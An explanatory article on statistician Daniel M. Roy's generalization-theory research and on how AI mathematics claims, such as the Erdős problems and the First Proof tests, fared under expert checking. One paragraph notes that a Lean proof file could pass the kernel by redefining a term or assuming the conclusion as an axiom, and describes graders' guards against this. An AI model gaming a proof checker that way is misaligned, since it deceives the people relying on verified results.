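# Daniel M. Roy and claims about what large language models can do

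## Who Daniel M. Roy is and what can be confirmed of his views

Daniel M. Roy is a machine-learning theorist and professor of statistics at the University of Toronto. Until the end of 2025 he was also research director of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He is now a visiting researcher in London at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He posts on X as @roydanroy. He studies the theory of learning from data, including when a system that did well on the examples it learned from will also do well on new ones. That question matters for most public arguments about what current AI systems can do.

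Those arguments mainly concern large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something, such as prove theorems or do a programmer's job. The most ambitious capability claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, so two people can agree about everything a system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

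The usual evidence for a capability claim is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Generalization is how well a trained model does on new cases from the same source as its training data. For example, a spam filter trained on one company's email generalizes if it also works on that company's new email. A good score there does not show whether the filter would work at a different company.

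### Career and research

Roy earned all three of his degrees at MIT, finishing his doctorate in 2011, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Daniel M Roy*. On his homepage, *Dan Roy aka daniel roy, daniel m roy, droy*, he names Leslie Kaelbling as his adviser and mentions working with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's group. His thesis on probabilistic programming won MIT's Sprowls award, which goes to the year's top theses in computer science, according to the University of Toronto's *Daniel Roy*.

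Probabilistic programming uses a computer program to describe a probability distribution. The program makes random choices, and the frequencies of its outcomes over many runs give the distribution. To learn from an observation, one fixes the matching part of the output and infers which random choices could plausibly have produced it. For example, if a program invents a 3D scene and renders it as a picture, one can fix the picture to be a real photograph, and the plausible scenes are then guesses at the shape of the object in it. Roy helped define Church, a language for writing such programs, and worked on its first implementation. He also studied whether a computer can calculate the conditional probabilities this inference requires at all.

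After MIT he went to Cambridge, where he held a Newton International Fellowship and then a research fellowship at Emmanuel College. He joined Toronto as an assistant professor in 2014 and was a founding member of the Vector Institute in 2017. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's *Daniel Roy* dates the appointment to 2017, with a renewal in 2023, while the Institute for Advanced Study lists it under 2019. CIFAR's date is probably more reliable, since the chair is its own. The Vector Institute named him research co-director in 2023, and he later became research director.

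Roy's work at Toronto includes both practical methods and pure statistics. The Vector Institute, in *Daniel Roy*, credits him with methods for compressing neural networks and for spreading their training across many machines. In statistics, he worked with Haosui Duanmu and David Schrittesser on admissible procedures. A statistical procedure is admissible if no rival does at least as well in every situation and better in some. A Bayesian procedure starts from a prior, a set of weights on the possible situations, and does as well as possible on average under those weights. Admissible and Bayesian procedures are nearly the same, and Roy and his coauthors made the match exact by allowing the prior to include infinitesimal weights. The Vector Institute says the problems he resolved this way were more than 70 years old. Roy has summed up some of his group's recent research as "removing assumptions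 from statistics".

Roy has long been interested in generalization, and he expected to work on it during his stay at the Institute for Advanced Study. In July 2024 he announced that his paper with four coauthors on generalization and memorization had won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By his count, ten of roughly 10,000 submissions received the award.

LLMs figure little in this work. The closest paper is *The Shaped Transformer* (2023), which Roy wrote with Lorenzo Noci and others. It analyses attention models, the family that includes nearly all LLMs, in the mathematical limit of infinite depth and width. No title from the past ten years on Roy's own publication list contains the words "language model". He can speak with authority about what it takes to show that a system has learned something, but his publications give him less standing on how a particular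 commercial model behaves.

### The move to Google DeepMind

Roy writes in an undated copy of his homepage that he stepped down as the Vector Institute's research director on 31 December 2025 to join Google DeepMind as a visiting researcher. He adds that he is on leave from Toronto and is taking no new students or postdocs. The Vector Institute still lists him as a faculty member without mentioning Google, which fits with a leave of absence.

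Google develops and sells LLMs, so whatever Roy says about AI companies from 2026 onward, he says while working at one of them. He had a smaller tie to Google before that, a Google Faculty Research Award in 2017. These ties are reasons to check when he wrote a given post and whether it concerns a product of Google's or of a rival, but they don't show that his judgement is slanted.

### The record of his views

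Roy's opinions about AI are far harder to document than his career. Web searches for his name together with AI hype, AGI and LLM reasoning found no post, interview or talk in which he takes a position, praises LLMs or changes his mind. The searches did not cover existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and his view of that is unknown.

One post with real content survives, in me.sh's *Daniel Roy*, an automatically generated profile that dates it 5 December without a year. It is about peer review at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. Other people had been complaining about the heavy load that year on area chairs (ACs), the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of submitted papers. Roy disagreed: "Our top researchers, ACs, are finally playing a real role." He compared them to action editors at a journal, who take reviewers'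 opinions and then make the decision themselves. Roy is himself an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The profile contains no replies to the post.

The post is probably his, but there is some doubt. The same profile links to a different Dan Roy, at Texas State University's business school, and includes a suggested question about Daniel Roy's "background in business development", which does not fit the Toronto statistician. Still, a business professor is unlikely to have strong feelings about ICLR area chairs. Because me.sh lists Roy as Vector's research director, he seems to have written the post before he joined Google DeepMind, though automated profiles are often out of date.

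The profile's only other post, from 18 January, is the single word "This." It was presumably an endorsement, but the material it referred to is missing.

All this is poor evidence that Roy has said nothing about LLMs, because search engines index only a fraction of what people write on X and Bluesky. X also hides much of its content from visitors without an account, and a deleted post may leave no trace. Screenshots often lack the date or the message that the author was answering. A researcher could argue about LLMs online for years, and an ordinary web search would find almost none of it. Anyone who attributes a view on AI hype to Roy, sceptical or enthusiastic, therefore needs to produce the post.

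Roy's publications do not establish his views on what large language models can do. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, a 2012 chapter he wrote with Cameron Freer and Tenenbaum for a volume on Alan Turing's legacy, comes closest to a general statement about AI. It describes an approach based on probabilistic programming, which is a different technique, and it came out ten years before ChatGPT, so it does not show what Roy thinks of current language models.

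## What Roy's research says about evidence that a model has learned

Roy's papers show that he does not accept a low error rate on the training examples as enough evidence that a system has learned. Modern neural networks often have many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) than training examples, so they can fit those examples whether or not there is any pattern in them. Zhang, Bengio and others showed this by training image classifiers on random labels. The training error still fell almost to zero, although there was no pattern to learn. With correct labels, the same kind of network also did well on new images.

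Testing on images held back from training tells the two cases apart, but it doesn't explain why one network generalizes and the other fails. Theorists look for an explanation in generalization bounds, which are upper limits, proven to hold with a stated probability, on a model's error on new data. They compute these bounds from the model and its training data, without a test set.

Classical bounds depend on how many different patterns of labels a type of network could fit. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the network could label in every possible way. If that number exceeds the size of the training set, the network might have been able to fit any labels, so fitting the right ones isn't evidence that it has learned. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give an example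 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a network with 72 units in its first layer has 56,448 connections in that layer, more than the 55,000 training images. The VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, and the classical bound then allows an error above 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no classifier could violate it. Dziugaite and Roy also tried newer bounds that depend on the size of the weights, and these were vacuous too.

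### How the 2017 bound works

Dziugaite and Roy measured how precisely training had to set the weights. If small random changes to the weights hardly affect the network's error, its weights lie in a broad region of good solutions, and specifying that region takes little information. A network that has fitted noise should need its weights set much more precisely.

Their method, called PAC-Bayes, compares two probability distributions over the weights. The first is the prior, *P*, which one must choose before looking at the training data. Dziugaite and Roy used a bell curve for each weight, centred on its random starting value. After ordinary training, they built the second distribution, *Q*, from bell curves centred near the trained weights, each with its own width. They then adjusted *Q* to make the bound as low as possible. Wider curves generally bring *Q* closer to *P* but raise the training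 error, so the best *Q* balances the two. The bound applies to a "stochastic" network, which draws new weights from *Q* for every prediction.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every *Q* satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat{e}\,\|\,e) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound fail. The training error *ê* is an average over networks drawn from *Q*. The true error *e* is the same networks' average error on new cases from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the average of ln(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) over weights *w* drawn from *Q*, where *Q*(*w*) and *P*(*w*) are the probability densities at *w*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as *Q* concentrates on weights that *P* made improbable.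 The lower-case kl is the same quantity for two error rates:

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart, so the inequality limits how much the true error can exceed the training error.

*P* must be chosen in advance. Otherwise, one could look at the data, set *P* equal to *Q* and make the KL term zero. A network that had fitted pure noise would then get an excellent bound.

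### A worked example

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-way choice between digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, so random guessing is wrong half the time. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters. For this network, *m* is 55,000, KL(*Q*‖*P*) is 5,144, *ê* is 0.028 and δ is 0.025.

The logarithm ln(55,000/0.025) is about 14.6, so the right-hand side is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999, or roughly 0.094. The bound is the largest *e* for which kl(0.028‖*e*) stays at or below that figure. Trying *e* = 0.161 gives

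0.028 × ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094.

The true error is therefore at most 16.1%. The guarantee holds with probability 0.965, because Dziugaite and Roy allowed another 1% risk for estimating *ê* by sampling and made a tiny correction for choosing the width of *P* from a preset list. Demanding more confidence would barely loosen the bound, since lowering δ to one in a million would raise the logarithm only from 14.6 to about 24.7, which is negligible beside 5,144.

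The stochastic network's error on 10,000 held-out images was about 3.4%, and the bound is nearly five times that. The bound is still far below 50%, which proves that the network learned something about digits that carries over to new ones. Across all the networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22% and rose only modestly as the networks grew to more than two million parameters.

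The random-label control makes the result much more convincing. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with the same 600-unit layer on labels chosen by coin flip. After 120 passes through the data instead of 20, its training error was 0.7%, and its test error was 50.8%, no better than guessing. The KL term rose to 201,131, about 39 times its earlier value, and a simplified form of the bound was 135.2%. The PAC-Bayes bound distinguished true labels from random ones without using the test images, whereas any bound that depends only on the network's architecture gives the same figure for both.

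A vacuous bound isn't evidence that a network failed to learn, however. It may only mean that the proof technique was too weak.

### Why average success is not enough

By 2020 researchers had proposed many bounds and looser "generalization measures", but they had no agreed way to tell which ones explained generalization. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020, with Roy as last author) evaluates each measure by its predictions. If changing one feature of a network raises its generalization error, a good measure should rise too.

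They trained networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while varying the width, depth, learning rate and amount of training data. Each comparison paired two setups that differed in exactly one respect, and they trained each setup ten times. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in error was too small to distinguish from noise, which left more than 1.6 million rankings across 24 measures. They recorded each measure's worst result in any comparison as well as its average success, which Jiang and others had used in earlier work. Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

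A measure's average error can hide the cases where it fails. A measure that is always right in 95 comparisons and always wrong in five has an average error of 5%, but it is useless for problems like those five. One measure derived from PAC-Bayes did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely when depth increased from four to five. Some measures based on the size of the weights rose when small networks got more training data, although the error was falling.

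Part of the reason is that a measure can track a by-product of good learning. In a simple linear classifier, for example, the overall size of the weights may correlate with the error. But doubling every weight leaves every prediction the same, so the size can't cause the error.

A measure fails the worst-case test if it gets a single comparison wrong. When measures failed, Dziugaite and colleagues looked for settings where those measures did work, and found some. For example, most measures responded correctly to changes in the amount of training data.

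They remark in their discussion that in this field "claims of progress outpace actual progress". The remark is about empirical work on generalization theory and appeared two years before ChatGPT, so it is not Roy's verdict on AI hype. Roy's papers show the scientific standards he applies to explanations of learning, but they don't address AI companies or public excitement over LLMs.

### Memorizing and learning

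Roy's prizewinning ICML paper, *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), shows that a learner can memorize training data and still learn. People who doubt LLMs, however, often argue that a model has not learned because it has only memorized its training data. The paper's result concerns problems in which a learner sees random examples and must choose a point whose average loss on new examples is small. These problems are convex, meaning that the loss has no false valleys where the learner could get stuck, so they are much simpler than training a neural network.

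Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much a learner memorizes. Two examples are drawn for each place in the training set, and a coin flip decides which one goes in. CMI is how many bits of information the learner's output gives about the coin flips to an observer who sees all the pairs. Each training example can contribute at most one bit.

Attias and colleagues constructed a problem in which every learner that gets within ε of the best possible loss has a CMI of at least a constant times 1/ε² on some data source. The most efficient learners need only about 1/ε² examples to reach that accuracy, so their output must reveal a fixed fraction of the training set, however large the set becomes. The paper also describes an adversary that takes the output and a single example and judges whether the example was in the training set. It can identify a fixed fraction of the training set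 while almost never mistaking a new example for a training example.

In the simplest version of the problem, each example is a long list of numbers that are all the same size but can be positive or negative. The learner has to find the direction of the average of the population the examples are drawn from. Its only information about that average is its sample, so an accurate answer has to point partly towards the training examples. If the lists are long enough, this is detectable for each example.

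The same result shows a weakness in a family of generalization bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error by the square root of CMI divided by the number of examples. For the most efficient learners in this problem, the bound is too large to be informative, even though these learners succeed.

This theorem concerns specially constructed problems with very many dimensions, and it doesn't show that LLMs have to memorize. A follow-up that Roy co-wrote, *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025), shows that the need to memorize depends heavily on the problem. It compares memorization with differential privacy, a guarantee that a learner's output hardly depends on any one example. In many convex problems, learners can avoid memorizing even a single example if they settle for the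 accuracy that privacy allows, but efficient learners that do noticeably better must memorize a fixed fraction of their training examples. Standard classification lacks this sharp divide, and learning may require only a small part of a large training set to be identifiable.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in language models directly in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 675 megabytes for the largest. As the training data grew, the models memorized until this capacity was full, and then memorization of particular texts fell as they began to generalize. Finding memorized passages in an LLM is therefore weak evidence that it has learned nothing else, though still a good reason to doubt a test whose answers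 were in the training data.

### Bounds for language models

The 2017 result is now history as a technical achievement. The first non-vacuous bounds for LLMs came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, and they depend on compression. The prior gives a model more probability the shorter the file that can describe it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

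$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *R*(*h*) is the expected loss of model *h* on new documents, *R̂*(*h*) is its average loss on the training documents, Δ is the range of possible losses and *m* is the number of training documents. The term ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is roughly the model's compressed size. A model gets a good bound if it fits its training text and also compresses to something small compared with the number of documents.

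Lotfi and colleagues trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. It predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The table gives their results, and lower figures are better throughout.

| | Compressed model | Original model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on errors in predicting the next token | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound on how often the right token is missing from the top 100 guesses | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |
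| Bound on loss, in bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text, in bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |

Only the compressed model has useful guarantees, but it is far worse than the original and often wrote ungrammatical text. The guarantees were a mathematical advance because they proved that a language model had found regularities that extend to new documents, but they gave very little information about the models people were using.

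Progress since then has come largely from counting tokens as data points, because a training set has far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. The only compression they needed was storing each weight with fewer bits. But the guarantee became narrower, covering only fresh next tokens after passages already in the training data. It also applies to the compressed copy and may not hold for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out.

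Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bounds and tested them on models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When data and model size grew together, the guaranteed maximum gap between training loss and expected loss shrank. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the bound adds about 1.8, for a guaranteed loss of about 3.8. Random guessing would score about 11. A loss of 3.8 is comparable to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens out of 50,000, while the training loss corresponds to about seven. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduced a compression method whose bounds improve with model size even when the amount of data stays fixed.

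The work closest to current arguments about LLM abilities concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They first trained a full-strength "teacher", then trained a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable values, which they rounded to save more space. The generalization bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size and training do not loosen it.

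The method produced guarantees for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the starting model and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. This is good evidence that such training can teach a model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The guarantee assumes that the starting model, like *P* in 2017, doesn't already depend on the training problems. Zhu and colleagues used public question sets, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply if Qwen's earlier training included some of those questions.

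A properly separate test set is usually better than a bound for estimating a model's accuracy. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than ordinary test estimates. But a bound has the advantage of connecting good performance to a property of the model, such as how far it can be compressed.

These guarantees don't settle whether LLMs can reason, produce new ideas or amount to AGI, because they cover only new cases from the same source as the training data. For a different source, Zhu and colleagues need fresh examples with known answers. The compression term then drops out of their formula, leaving only sampling error, so the bound becomes a conventional test. A proof of an open mathematical problem isn't a random draw from a known set of problems, so the proof itself has to be checked. AGI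 is even harder to cover with a bound, since nobody has agreed on which tasks to average the error over.

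## How claims about large language models have stood up to checking

Where a generalization bound can't settle a capability claim, it helps to split the claim into separate questions:

- What exactly did the company claim?
- Was the result new?
- Who or what checked it?
- How many attempts failed?
- How much did people help?
- Does the ability carry over to other tasks?

A proof that a model finds on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one it finds on its first, but it is a much worse guide to what the model will do with the next problem. Publishing successes without saying how many attempts failed is selective reporting, which the mathematician Terence Tao criticized in a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) summarize the lecture in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call the solutions that companies announce "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that companies often don't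 disclose costs or human guidance, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where experts can usually establish whether a claim was true.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks at erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and claimed progress on eleven more, The Decoder reported.

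Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, then head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

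Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, also deleted his post and said people had misunderstood him. In a longer explanation that Marcus quotes in *Erdosgate*, Bubeck wrote that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about tools that help researchers find and connect existing work. He pointed to a post of 11 October, in which he had joked that GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago".

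Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLM companies, did not believe Bubeck. The earlier joke supports Bubeck's account of what he thought GPT-5 had done. But it shows that he knew the difference between finding a paper and finding a proof, and he let readers of his later post assume GPT-5 had found a proof.

The claim that made the announcement news was wrong, but the literature search was still useful, since papers on an old problem can be scattered and use different terms for the same thing.

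OpenAI had a real result of this kind seven months later, in May 2026. One of its unreleased models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians, including Bloom, check the proof. Quanta Magazine describes it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Bloom and Adamczewski count it among three AI solutions to Erdős problems that they call a "watershed moment".

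### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set out to learn whether AI could answer research questions without an expert's help. They chose ten questions from their own work, which they had answered but never published the answers to, and posted the answers encrypted. Their paper, *First Proof* (2026), specifies no formal grading scheme, and they did not enforce rules on how people used the AI systems.

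OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six answers had a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowers the figure to five, because mathematicians' comments had convinced the company that its answer to problem 2 was wrong.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after hearing from experts. The model was also still in training, and it solved problems 9 and 10 before later versions solved 6 and then 4. The score of five out of ten therefore combines the work of several versions, with human help.

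Choosing the best of even a few attempts can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five. If it makes five independent attempts, and an expert always recognizes a correct one, it will appear to solve about 67% of such problems (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI did not give the number of attempts for each problem, so nobody can correct its score for this. It conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts in this round did far better than their public models, so the results were also a poor guide to what a customer could expect.

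The organizers then tightened the rules. For the second batch of problems, graded by June 2026, they ran four AI systems themselves and had at least two specialists referee each answer. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the referees judged at least one answer essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions for seven of the ten problems. Selection also raises that figure, because a problem counted if any of the four systems solved it.

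In the third batch, in October 2026, each system had one attempt and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, solved seven of the ten problems, and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine. Three others solved four, three and none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes the scoring, which ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. GPT-6 Astra did better without human selection than OpenAI's internal model had done with human selection eight months earlier. The problems and grading had changed, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but there is no longer much doubt that an LLM can solve such problems on its own.

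### The ten proofs

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presented ten new results from an internal version of Astra. One concerned groups, which are mathematical descriptions of sets of symmetries. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate its structure. Every group anyone had examined was sofic until Astra constructed the first exception.

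OpenAI released each proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians were asking about. A file could also get past the kernel by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by assuming the conclusion as an axiom. In their own tests, Adamczewski and Bloom guard against both by comparing each submission with a trusted copy of the statement, rejecting extra axioms and running the whole proof through the kernel again.

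Bloom called the ten results "big news". The dispute was about how much of the reasoning was new. OpenAI had first described the problems as having "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected that the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which OpenAI had not cited. The main step in the proof about sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

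Miller considered this research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed its wording. The theorems were still new, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument about sofic groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

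A computer check also does little to help people understand a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the manuscript on one of the ten results spends pages on routine setup and then passes quickly over the crucial step.

### Counting the failures

OpenAI described the ten results as "a selection", and it put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. (He took the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, but OpenAI gave it as the total.)

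Adamczewski, who works at the AI research group Epoch AI, and Bloom tested five models on 68 difficult Erdős conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. The two successful runs cost $218 and $247, but with the failures included, each solution cost about $10,000.

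They then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures and more than $220,000 of computing. The cheapest successful runs for the five conjectures cost about $1,600 combined. The $220,000 overstates the cost of solving the five, because some of it was spent solving the same conjectures again. Even so, a company that quoted only the $1,600 would be giving an accurate but very misleading figure.

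OpenAI did say how many problems it had attempted for its next large release. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after attempting about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. That makes about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

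People seem to have done little to steer this work. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A year earlier, people were usually more involved, as when Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, solved an open problem in optimization with GPT-5. He spent about twelve hours going through its suggestions, discarded the wrong ones and wrote the final proof himself, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025).

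The October release also made the results on the 68 Erdős conjectures out of date. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's new papers.

### Where capability stands

On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the conjecture, the most extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than in the worst case. 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. The result holds in every dimension and implies two other central conjectures: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn around. OpenAI's *Working with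 academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

At the time of the Erdős episode, Tao thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up chores such as literature searches. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but within a year AI had become useful for more than such chores.

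Benchmark scores have risen quickly too. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which is a reason for suspicion. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over several runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, so access to the answers doesn't explain those five.

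Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score was 8%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark. Anthropic's announcement reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

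### Exams, paid work and AGI

Much of the gap between the exam and the paid work probably comes from task length. An exam question is self-contained and has a definite answer, while a freelance project can involve many files and decisions, and one bad mistake can make the whole result unusable. Suppose a project takes 20 steps, and an agent gets each step right 97% of the time but can't correct its errors. It would score 97% on an exam made up of single steps but finish only about 54% of its projects (0.97²⁰). Training may widen the gap, since a computer can more easily reward a correct answer in mathematics than a good advertisement.

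Leading in one field doesn't guarantee leading in another. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined index for mathematics. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, raised the same issue about the October proofs. He wrote that the new system could be a step toward AGI or depend on methods that work only where a computer can verify the answer. He also complained that nobody knew anything about the failure rate. That was unfair, because OpenAI had given the number of problems it attempted. His doubt about whether the methods would work in other fields was reasonable, and more proofs won't resolve it.

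People can draw opposite conclusions from these scores because there is no agreed test for AGI. Someone who thinks expert-level exam results are enough could call Claude Fable 5.2 close to AGI, but anyone more concerned with paid work could answer that it fell short of the professionals on almost 59% of the freelance projects.

The low score is still fairly good evidence that the model doesn't match people across most intellectual tasks. A high score would be weaker evidence that a model does match them, because a freelancer starts with a client's brief, whereas many jobs, including research, consist largely of deciding what needs doing. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.
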